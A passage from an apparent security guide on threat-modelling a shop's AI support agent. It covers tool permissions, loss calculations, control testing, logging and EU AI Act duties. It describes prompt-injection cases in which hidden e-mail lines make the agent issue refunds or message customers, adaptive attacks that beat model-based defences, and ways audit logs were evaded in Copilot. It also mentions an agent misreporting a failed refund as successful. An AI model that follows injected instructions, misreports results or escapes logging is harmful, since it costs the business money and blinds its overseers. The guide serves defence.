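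One of those machines held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs. On 29 October, the attackers used the token to deploy a container and run a script against the service that authorises payments. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then took other currencies. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

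Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what rights the AI tool held or how it gave access to the other machines, so it is unclear whether tighter limits on the tool would have stopped the theft. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element of the hack, and counts an overly broad deployment permission among the familiar ones.

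The deployment token would have been easy to identify as critical, because it runs code. The AI tool might have seemed harmless in an inventory that recorded only whether it could access the wallets. A team should therefore also check which machines each tool can reach and which credentials are on them.

### How much an attacker could take

For rights that move money, the team can calculate an upper limit on the loss:

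exposure = value per call × calls per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

Suppose the refund service enforces the $500 per-refund cap and accepts 60 refunds a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice an attack and shut the agent down. The exposure is $500 × 60 × 30 = $900,000.

Now suppose the service allows at most $50 per refund and 10 refunds an hour, evenly spaced. In the same 30 minutes, it pays five refunds, or $250, which is 3,600 times less than before. The lower cap accounts for a factor of 10 and the slower rate for a factor of 360, so in this case limiting the rate reduces the total far more.

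The result depends on how programmers build the limit. If the service counts refunds and resets the count every hour, an attacker could take ten just before two o'clock and ten just after, for a total of $1,000. If it counts separately for each customer, an attacker with a hundred e-mail addresses gets a hundred times the limit.

The stopping time is the least reliable figure, because it is usually a guess. If an attack starts at two in the morning and nobody looks until eight, the original limits allow $10.8 million in refunds, and the tighter ones allow $3,000. A team can get a better estimate by staging an attack on a test copy and timing how long the staff take to shut it down. The "kill switch" Katmor suggests for each agent would shorten only the time between noticing an attack and stopping it.

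The formula gives the maximum harm that the limits permit, but a real attacker might run out of orders to refund long before reaching it. It works only for harm that builds up call by call. At PocketOS, one call did all the damage, so a limit of one deletion an hour would not have prevented it. The formula also doesn't cover harm that continues after the agent stops, as it would with the forwarded e-mail.

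### What the shared account can do

According to the database administrator's list, the shared service account can read and write every table. The warehouse program uses the account to update stock, and the accounting program uses it to correct invoices. Somebody added each right over the years as the need came up. The agent needs the account only to look up delivery dates.

This one fact changes several parts of the threat model:

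- The assumption that the shared account cannot change orders is false. The team marks it as invalidated and reopens the threats it excluded, including the inflated refund.
- The team can finally name who can write to the order records, and the answer includes anyone who can take over the agent by e-mail.
- A single query could delete the customer table. This right is critical on the sixth test unless the shop has shown that it can restore the table.
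- The $250 limit may not hold. If the refund service keeps its cap and its hourly count in this database, someone who controls the agent can raise the cap to $5,000 and keep setting the count back to zero.

If any table holds passwords or keys, the account also reads secrets, and the team has more credentials to trace.

### Reducing rights, and what it costs

| Remedy | At the shop | What an attacker can still do | Cost in usefulness |
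|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | The agent can no longer query the database | Misuse the other four tools | The agent can't answer questions that only a query would answer |
| Narrow the credential | A separate account that can only read the delivery table | Read any customer's delivery data | Each new task may need a new right, and someone has to grant it |
| Limit arguments and rates outside the model | At most $50 per refund and 10 refunds an hour, only for returned orders | Obtain a few small refunds | Larger refunds, and those in busy hours, wait for staff |
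| Use short-lived rights | A token that expires after 15 minutes | Anything the token allows until it expires | Long tasks can fail halfway, and the shop has to run a system that issues tokens |
| Require human approval | An employee confirms each refund above $50 | Whatever employees approve by mistake | Customers wait and employees spend time on checks |

Removing a tool is the easiest remedy to verify, and the shop may lose less by it than expected. If the agent uses database queries almost entirely for delivery dates, the shop can replace them with a tool that accepts an order number and returns a date. An ordinary program writes the query, so the model can no longer run queries of its own. The agent can then no longer answer unusual questions, such as whether a coat from 2023 came with a spare button.

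A narrower credential is the obvious choice when the agent does need the tool, but rights that fit one task exactly can block the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that developers are tempted to hand out broad credentials from the start because a flexible agent is valuable. Some newer systems work out the rights for each task from the wording of the request. The same paper warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more rights than the user wanted. The shop's tasks are few and repetitive, so fixed rights should suit it better.

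The shop can estimate how much a limit on refunds would delay them. Suppose one conversation in ten ends in a refund, which makes 200 refunds a day, or about eight an hour on average. A limit of ten an hour is above that average, but customers write mostly during the day, and after the winter sales the queue would grow for hours. With a limit of 40 an hour, the exposure over 30 minutes would still be only $1,000 if the refunds were evenly spaced.

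Short-lived rights help most with credentials that people leave behind. If the token on the disk at PocketOS had expired, the agent could not have used it. Short-lived rights do little against prompt injection, because the attacker acts while the agent's rights are valid. Even a right that expires after fifteen minutes lasts much longer than the incidents at PocketOS (nine seconds) and Binance (four minutes).

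Human approval lets the shop continue to offer large refunds it would otherwise have to forbid. If 120 of the 200 daily refunds exceed $50 and each check takes two minutes, an employee spends four hours a day on them. These checks protect the shop only if the employee catches the bad requests, which the shop would have to test.

*Authorization Architectures* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such measures. It proposes measuring attacks prevented, false denials (legitimate actions that a limit blocks), the burden on users and the delay. The shop can measure false denials by logging what a proposed limit would block for two weeks, without enforcing it. This is a reasonable way to choose between a limit of 10 refunds an hour and one of 40. A trial before removing the right to write to every table would only prolong the danger, since no task needs that right.

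The team proposes to replace database queries with the delivery-date tool and to give that tool its own read-only account. The head of operations has to decide, and until then the tool's rights are an open risk. If the head of operations keeps the queries, the entry should list the tasks that need them.

### Checklist for tool rights

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the list of tools come from the settings of the running agent? | "Tool list unconfirmed", with the person who will check the settings and a date |
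| Has the team searched everything the agent can read for stray credentials? | The files, settings and machines still to search |
| Does the list of what each credential permits come from the system that enforces it? | "Effective rights unknown"; treat the tool as critical until someone finds out |
| Does some task need every right on the list? | Each excess right, with the proposed remedy and its cost in usefulness |
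| Has someone with authority approved each critical right and each dangerous combination? | An open risk, with the name of the person who has to decide |
| Can the team state the largest possible loss, with evidence for each factor? | The factor without evidence; treat the loss as unlimited until someone measures it |

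## Finding controls that are missing or untested

The delivery-date tool and its read-only account are still only proposals, and other controls in the shop's threat model may be too. To find out which controls exist, the team matches every threat with the controls meant to deal with it.

### Setting threats against controls

MAESTRO classifies controls as preventive, detective, corrective (such as backups) or deterrent. Every threat rated critical or high needs at least one preventive and one detective control. The playbook also flags any threat that has only one control, whatever its rating, because no other control remains if that one fails.

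The team also records the state of each control:

- **Not designed:** nobody has worked out what the control should do.
- **Designed but not built:** a document describes it, but no code or setting carries it out.
- **Built but untested:** the code or setting exists, but nobody has tried to get past it.
- **Tested:** someone tried to get past it on the running system and failed, on a recorded date.

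Four of the shop's threats look like this:

| Threat | Rating | Preventive controls | Detective controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4: a hidden line in an e-mail makes the agent issue a large refund | High | $500 cap (built but untested); refunds go only to the card that paid (tested) | Finance staff's daily refund report (built but untested) | Meets the rule |
| T10: an attacker obtains many refunds of up to $500 | High | Hourly limit (not designed; nobody has chosen a number) | The same daily report | No preventive control; flagged |
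| T11: a hidden line makes the agent send fake payment requests to other customers | High | List of permitted recipients (designed; state unknown) | None | No detective control; flagged |
| T12: a database query deletes the customer table | Critical | Delivery-date tool in place of queries (designed but not built) | None | No detective control; flagged |

T4 meets the rule on paper, but none of the four threats meets it if only tested controls count. Applying the rule both ways is useful because *Templates* treats the gap between planned and implemented controls as a key sign of risk.

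Another weakness of the rule is that it counts controls separately even when one failure could defeat several. For example, the $500 cap and a future hourly limit would fail together if both were stored in the database that the shared account can change. The team should therefore note what each control depends on.

### Looking for each control in the code

In MAESTRO's code validation phase, the team works out where in the code or settings each listed control should be, then checks whether it is there. If it is, the team records the file, function and line numbers. The team also looks for signs that someone has undermined or postponed a control, such as passwords written into the code, disabled security features, errors that the program silently ignores, and "TODO" comments. Finally, it checks whether automated tests cover each control.

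The shop's design document says that the e-mail tool may write only to the customer who started the conversation and to three staff addresses. The engineer opens the tool's code and finds no check, only the comment "TODO: check recipient" just above the line that sends the message. The programmer had put the check off until after the launch, and the threat model had listed it as a control ever since. The control's state is "designed but not built".

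The engineer does find the refund cap in the refund service's code. The cap remains "built but untested" because nobody has sent the two trial requests, for $500.00 and $500.01, or checked whether the shared account can change it.

If the team can't see the code but can see settings and permissions, it validates those. If it has no access at all, it skips the phase, and under MAESTRO every control then counts as planned unless the supplier has attested to it or an outside auditor has reported on it. For example, if the shop's model supplier advertises a filter against prompt injection but there is no attestation or audit report, the shop should calculate its risk as if the filter did not exist. An auditor's report is better evidence than the supplier's own statement. The shop could also test the filter by attacking it, which requires no access to the code.

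Reading code can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Lv and colleagues, who audited coding agents by running them, describe a check in the agent Aider that validates one model's output before another model acts on it. A single argument in the program switches the check off, so someone who only confirmed that the check existed would have marked it as built. Code that looks dangerous may be harmless because an attacker can't reach it or another defence blocks the attack. On Langflow, a platform for building agents, the researchers' software confirmed 11 vulnerabilities by triggering them, while a tool that only reads code confirmed none.

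### What the missing list does to one risk

MAESTRO starts from a threat's inherent risk, which combines its severity with its likelihood before any controls. It then lowers this to a residual risk, based on whether controls exist and how effective they are. T11's inherent risk is high because anyone can e-mail the agent, and the agent can read every customer's address in the order database. The recipient list would be an effective control, so the threat model had listed the residual risk as low.

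| State of the list | Whom one hidden line can reach | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed, or designed but not built | Every customer in the order database | High |
| Built but untested | Unknown | High until someone tests it |
| Tested | The address the attacker wrote from | Low |

The middle row is stricter than MAESTRO, which counts a control as in place once it is found in the code. The stricter reading suits this control because it is easy to test. An engineer calls the e-mail tool directly and tries to write to an outside address, including in the copy and blind-copy fields, which a poorly written check might not cover.

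Even a tested list leaves some risk, because an attacker who forges a customer's address can get the agent to reply to that customer. The attacker must forge a separate e-mail for each victim, though. Theft of other customers' orders through replies is a different threat and needs its own row.

### Controls that depend on a model

A few tests can settle whether a recipient list enforced by ordinary code works, but many defences against prompt injection depend on a model. The prompt may tell the model to ignore instructions in e-mails, or a second model may screen the e-mails first. These defences need repeated tests because a model's answers vary and attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

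Figures that Anthropic published in July 2026 show that attackers are much more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. A single attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. In a separate test on coding tasks, 0.56% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them.

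The successes must have clustered in a few weak scenarios, because the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The shop will therefore probably learn more from testing many different situations than from repeating one.

Fixed collections of known attacks are also a poor test because they don't adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds, keeps the attempts that came closest, rewrites them and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rearrange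 or mark up the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Human attackers did better still, and together they beat every defence they faced.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

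The length of a test matters too. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's instructions and compared nine set-ups, including one with no defence. Their attacker tried ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. After 25 rounds, the five single defences that relied on a model had leaked only in part. All five later had a critical leak, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. These failures came suddenly, after long periods in which almost nothing leaked, so a team that stopped testing early would have had little warning.

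The only individual defence that held was a filter in ordinary code, which blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. Neither it nor a combination that included it leaked anything in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers counted a leak only when the exact text appeared in the reply, which is also what the filter blocks, so both the filter and the count could have missed a disguised secret, such as one spelled backwards. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

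*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides better evidence for controls outside the model. It tested Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten one, and the paper calls the contrast with model-based defences suggestive, not conclusive. The more convincing argument for these controls is that the wording of an e-mail can't change a correctly built list of allowed addresses.

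Defences inside the model still have some value. In Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against the newer Opus 5. Software that screens what the tools return reduced the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. The test also favoured the attacker, since criminals can rarely practise on the exact system they will attack, and many attempts may attract attention. At the shop, 200 attempts would be a tenth of a day's e-mail. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers general prevention impossible but thinks defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

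Stronger attackers can undo some of that progress. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defending models resisted less against stronger attacking models. The team should therefore date each test result and repeat the test when the model or prompt changes or better attack tools appear.

In the table, the team can count a model-based defence as making an attack less likely, but it shouldn't be the only preventive control for a high or critical threat. MAESTRO similarly calls a guardrail that works 99% of the time inadequate for critical threats.

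### People who approve requests

The shop is considering having an employee confirm each refund above $50. An employee can notice problems that a program would miss, but only while paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

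Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes mattered less than on their own projects. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background were more careful during a simulated day of errands. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as the agent reading their bank transactions. Another group could set rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

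Approvals fail partly because there are too many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Of the 290 problem reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 105 involved user review. In 80, the approval was automatic, for example because users had turned off approval requests. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do.

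*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the request may also lack the information needed to decide. "Refund $80 for order 5512?" omits whether the coat came back and that this customer has already had three refunds today. The shop should show both facts next to the button. Asking less often should also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

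The shop can test its employees like any other control, by mixing false requests into the 120 real ones each day and making sure that no false request pays out. Some should come late in the shift, when attention is likely to be lowest. If the employees catch 20 out of 20, they could still be missing up to about 14% of false requests, because someone who misses 14% has a 5% chance (0.86^20) of catching 20 in a row. Until the shop runs such a test, approval is "built but untested" at best.

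### A ready-made list of controls

A team can fill in its table only with controls it has thought of. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework, which a team can use as a starting list. Its draft register links 46 risks to 88 controls. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency.

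A team using ARC first identifies what its agent can do, such as run code or carry out business transactions. Each capability adds risks to those that come with any agent's components and design. The team rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, keeps those that reach its organisation's thresholds, and looks up the controls for them. Level 0 controls are mandatory, the team should adopt or adapt those at Level 1, and Level 2 is for high-risk systems. In a worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web starts with 38 risks. Ten reach the thresholds, and these lead to 17 controls. Two of the ten are numbered 053 and 054, but the published register ends at 046, so a team should work from the register and not copy the example.

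For agents that manage data, ARC recommends storage that keeps deleted items recoverable. The shop's table had no corrective control for T12, the deletion of the customer table, and this recommendation could have prompted the team to add one. Khoo and colleagues argue that threat-modelling methods such as MAESTRO are too complex for developers without security training, who build many agents.

Critics often object that standard lists encourage box-ticking. A developer who ticks "human approval" may mean that a document mentions it or that someone tested it last week. ARC also includes some weak controls in Level 0, its highest priority, such as markers around untrusted text and detectors for prompt injection. Adaptive attackers have beaten both. ARC gives a lower priority, Level 1, to letting the agent only propose a transaction while a separate program carries it out. Khoo and colleagues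 acknowledge that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

A list of controls can also omit one that is needed. For official communication, ARC suggests predefined templates and human approval of sensitive messages, but not a list of permitted recipients. The shop could have implemented every control suggested there and still left T11 open.

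Khoo and colleagues want a central team to audit the completed checklists. That would answer much of the objection if the auditors ask to see the code and the test results. The shop can do the same on a small scale. It can use ARC to look for missing rows in its table, then replace each tick with one of the four states and the evidence for it.

### Checklist for controls

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
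|---|---|
| Does every critical or high threat have at least one preventive and one detective control? | The missing control as "not designed", with the person who will design it |
| Does every threat have a second control that would survive the failure of the first? | A "single control" flag, with whatever the existing controls depend on |
| Can someone point to the code or setting that carries out each control? | "Designed but not built"; recalculate the residual risk without the control |
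| Has someone tried to get past each control since it last changed? | "Built but untested", with the test to run, the person responsible and a date |
| Does every high or critical threat have a preventive control that doesn't rely on a model's behaviour? | An open risk, with the limit to build outside the model and the date of the last adaptive test |
| Has the team measured how many bad requests its approvers catch? | "Approval untested"; do not let it lower the residual risk |

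## Checking whether the logs would show an attack or an error

Two of the four threats in the shop's table of controls had no detective control, and the other two relied on the same daily refund report. A detective control can only use what a program has recorded, so for each threat the team asks what record would prove it had happened and looks for that record.

The team can see the gaps in its logs only by comparing them with the threats. If it looked at the logs alone, it would find plenty of records. The mail server keeps every message sent, the refund service keeps every payment, the database keeps a list of commands, and the agent program saves the full text of one conversation in ten.

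| Threat | Record that would prove it | What the shop has |
|---|---|---|
| T4: a hidden line in an e-mail makes the agent issue a large refund | The refund, linked to everything the model read beforehand | The refund, usually without the conversation |
| T7: the model misplaces a decimal point | The amount requested, next to the price of the order | The amount |
| T9: a thief uses the agent's credentials directly | A refund that matches no conversation | No way to tell, because most honest refunds match no saved conversation either |
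| T11: the agent sends fake payment requests to other customers | Each recipient, next to the customer who started the conversation | The recipient |
| T12: a query deletes the customer table | The command and the program that sent it | The command and the name of the shared account |

Suppose the daily report lists a $480 refund for a $48 scarf. T4, T7 and T9 could each have caused it, and the report would look the same in each case. The shop needs to know which one did, because the fixes differ. A thief who has the refund key can keep issuing refunds until someone replaces the key, but replacing it won't correct a misplaced decimal point.

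The team can find the places where nothing is recorded by going through its trust boundaries. The trust boundary form in *Templates* has a logging field that can be answered yes, no or partial. "Partial" is only useful if the team also writes down which events are not logged.

### What each entry should contain

Microsoft wants AI systems to log prompts and context, attribute actions clearly, signal when untrusted data influences an output, and keep audit trails that investigators can use. For an agent, this comes down to one entry per tool call, with a time, a conversation number and six fields:

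| Field | Example at the shop | What the team can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | The customer's message, two wiki passages with their page versions, one order record | Whether someone planted an instruction, and where |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version number | Whether the trouble began with a change of model |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund, order 5512, $480 | What the agent asked for |
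| Credential used | The refund service key | Which program acted |
| Approval given | The employee's name, the time and what the screen showed | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| Result | Paid, refused or failed | Whether an attempt caused a loss |

Nobody can reliably tell which passage made a model act, so Microsoft's signal about untrusted data is hard to provide in full. The shop can at least record which untrusted passages were in the prompt. To do this for wiki text, it first has to store page names and versions in the search index, which currently doesn't keep them.

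The credential field is of little use when several programs share a login, as the agent does with the warehouse and accounting programs. This problem seems to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's. The separate account the team has proposed for the delivery-date tool would distinguish the agent's queries from those of the other programs.

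The logged result should come from the refund service, because the agent might report a failed refund as successful. The shop should also send log entries to a separate store, where the agent's credentials can add entries but not change or remove them. The shared account can write to every table, so if the log were in the same database, someone who took over the agent could issue refunds and then delete the evidence.

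### The gap in Copilot's audit log

The AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot can find and summarise a company's files. When it reads a file for an employee, the company's audit log should record it. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that this sometimes didn't happen. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it was enough to keep the access out of the log. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files without leaving a record.

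Korman is the main source for the case, and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* draws on his post. Korman says that Microsoft classified the flaw as "important", scheduled the full fix for 17 August and told him it had no plans to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the flaw as fixed, with no direct harm reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because the log entries that would have shown any harm were missing.

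Korman found the flaw by accident when he was trying to trigger log entries to test a product and some of them did not appear. A customer who only read the log would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the log looks the same whether an entry is missing or nobody opened the file.

The wording of a request could determine whether Copilot's log had an entry. The shop can avoid this weakness by having each tool's own service write the entry. The order service would then record every lookup, regardless of how the customer phrased the question or how the model answered it.

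### Planting events and looking for them

A team can look for such gaps by causing harmless events and checking whether they appear in the logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions it logs. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, then searched the log and compared the result with Microsoft's list.

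The logs were missing four kinds of event: changing how users log in to the agent, changing where it records conversations, sharing it, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off the recording of conversations, published the result, and then extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor. The company would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

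Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November, two of them were missing again. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells monitoring software, but anyone with a Copilot Studio account could have repeated the test. Logging can fail after a test has passed, so a team has to repeat its own tests on a schedule, even if it has changed nothing.

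At the shop, a test could go like this:

1. **Write down the expected entries first.** Otherwise it is easy to look at whatever turned up and find it sufficient.
2. **Choose a marker.** The engineer places and pays for an order under an invented surname that no customer has. An ordinary-looking name is better than a string of random characters, which a filter might catch for the wrong reason.
3. **Cause the event by every route.** The engineer requests a $1 refund through the agent, in several wordings, and then sends the same request straight to the refund service, as the thief in T9 would.
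4. **Wait, then search every log for the marker.** After 30 minutes, Datadog had found entries for only two kinds of action, so the wait has to be longer than the slowest log's delay.
5. **Check the fields as well as the entry.** Someone who didn't plant the event should try to reconstruct what happened from the logs alone.
6. **Find out whether anyone noticed.** The staff who watch for attacks should not know about the test in advance.

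For T11, the engineer calls the e-mail tool with an outside address that the shop controls. For T12, the database administrator creates an empty table with the marker as its name, and the engineer deletes it through the agent's query tool.

The shop has records of all three threats, but it has no alert for two of them and can't prove the cause of any. The refunds are in the next morning's report, but most have no link to an e-mail, and the refund sent directly looks like the others. The message to the outside address is in the mail server's log, which nobody reads. The deletion appears under the shared account, so the person reconstructing it can't tell whether the agent, the warehouse program or the accounting program was responsible.

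The sixth step also replaces a guessed stopping time in the exposure calculation with a measured one. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours.

Gaps in monitoring also occur at companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring in 2026 after an outside review found gaps.

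### How many organisations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 70% of organisations let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) shows that the figures come from a report by Illumio. Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. It sells software that limits which systems can reach each other, so it benefits if buyers worry about this problem.

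The two figures must overlap. If 70% have handed over decisions and 51% can't audit everything, at least 21% are in both groups.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the same survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. The lower figure of 49% probably reflects the words "every action", a standard that many ordinary computer systems would not meet either. But 49% may still be too high, because respondents were describing their own organisations and didn't need to have tested their logs. For example, a company that relied on Copilot's audit log in early 2025 could honestly have said yes.

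### How little silence proves

Suppose the shop's logs work and contain no incidents for a month. The shop has 60,000 conversations a month and logs a random 10% of them, so it has 6,000 logged conversations without an incident. How high could the true rate of incidents be?

The formula for catching a rare failure in test conversations applies here too. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no incident in *n* conversations falls to 5%:

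(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a sample of *n* with no cases would occur less than 5% of the time.

With *n* = 6,000, the bound is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. At 60,000 conversations a month, that is up to 30 incidents a month. A direct check gives nearly the same answer. If there were 30 incidents, the chance that a 10% sample missed them all would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

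This assumes that the shop recognises every incident it logs. If the program or person that examines the logged conversations catches only 60% of incidents, the bound rises to 0.05% / 0.6, or about 0.083%, which is 50 incidents a month. At up to $500 each, these could cost the shop up to $25,000 a month without the shop detecting any of them.

The 60% detection rate also needs evidence, which planted attacks can provide. If the detector catches 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At a detection rate of 36%, the bound would be 83 incidents a month.

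An average catch rate can also hide a kind of attack that is rarely caught, such as attacks in one language, and dividing by 0.6 does not correct for that. The planted attacks should therefore vary in language, format and route, and the team should record the catch rate for each kind.

The formula also requires a random sample. If the agent program saved only the first 200 conversations of each day, the sample would contain few from the evening, and an attacker who wrote at ten at night would never appear in it. Even a random sample describes only the month it came from. Attackers don't arrive at a steady rate, and one who finds a successful wording in December may use it a hundred times by New Year.

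Logging and examining every conversation would reduce the bound to three incidents a month, or five with the 60% detector. That is a large improvement, so the shop should ask what full logging would cost.

### Storage and privacy

Storage costs the shop very little. If the full record of a conversation takes 200 kilobytes, 2,000 conversations a day take up 400 megabytes, and six months of records take up about 73 gigabytes. The 200 kilobytes is an invented figure, but the shop could afford even ten times as much storage. A service with a billion conversations a day would have to consider the cost more carefully.

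Reading the records takes more work than storing them, and nobody can read 2,000 conversations a day, so it makes sense to store them all and have people read a random sample. The 3/*n* bound then applies to the sample they read, but when a customer reports a wrong refund, staff can still look up that conversation. They can also match every refund to a conversation, which reveals the thief in T9.

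Privacy is the stronger objection. Customers tell a shop where they live and when they will be away, and some explain that they are returning a dress because of an illness. A full log copies all of this into one more place that an attacker or a curious employee could read. *Templates* lists logging systems among the points where data is at higher risk, and flags for review any data that a company never destroys. EU data protection law also lets a company keep personal data only for as long as the data's purpose requires.

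Removing personal details before saving an agent's logs can also remove evidence. In T4, the evidence is a hidden line in the customer's own message, perhaps in white text or in an attachment, and a program that cleans messages before storing them might delete it.

A better compromise is to keep the fields longer than the full text. The shop could keep the tool, amount, credential, approval and result of every call for a year, with a code in place of the customer's name. It could keep the complete messages for 90 days, let only a few named employees open them, and log each time they do. The shop doesn't need to copy wiki passages into the log if it keeps old page versions, because the log entry can point to the version the model read.

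An investigation starting after 90 days would find the refund but not the e-mail that led to it. The shop can choose a longer period if its planted events and past complaints suggest that problems are discovered late.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will have less freedom to choose, because the EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems. Many of these systems are in sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A system that scores job applicants' CVs would normally count as high-risk, but the shop's support agent probably would not.

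The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The required fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

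Everyone else has to work out which events are relevant. A company could meet the general requirement by building an agent that logs automatically and still be unable to trace a refund to an e-mail, so it also needs to use the threats to decide what to log.

Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. They must also explain to customers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. Companies that use a high-risk system must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Such a company could break the law by deleting every record of a conversation after 90 days.

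None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in the sensitive fields, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | Logging and retention duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product or is one itself (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

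The rules cover high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A company planning a recruitment agent now should build in the logs from the start, because adding them after a redesign in 2028 would be harder and there would be no earlier records.

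### Checklist for telemetry

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| For each threat, does a record exist that would prove it had happened? | "Missing telemetry", with the threat and the record to create |
| Does every tool call leave an entry with all six fields? | The missing fields, and the threats that the team can't tell apart without them |
| Is the log out of reach of the agent's credentials? | An open risk that an attacker could erase the evidence, with the rights to remove |
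| Has the team found every event it planted since the last change, and within the agreed test interval? | "Coverage untested" or the events that failed to appear, with a date for the next test |
| When the team reports no incidents, does it give the sample size, the catch rate and the resulting bound? | "Incident rate unknown"; do not use the silence to lower a risk rating |
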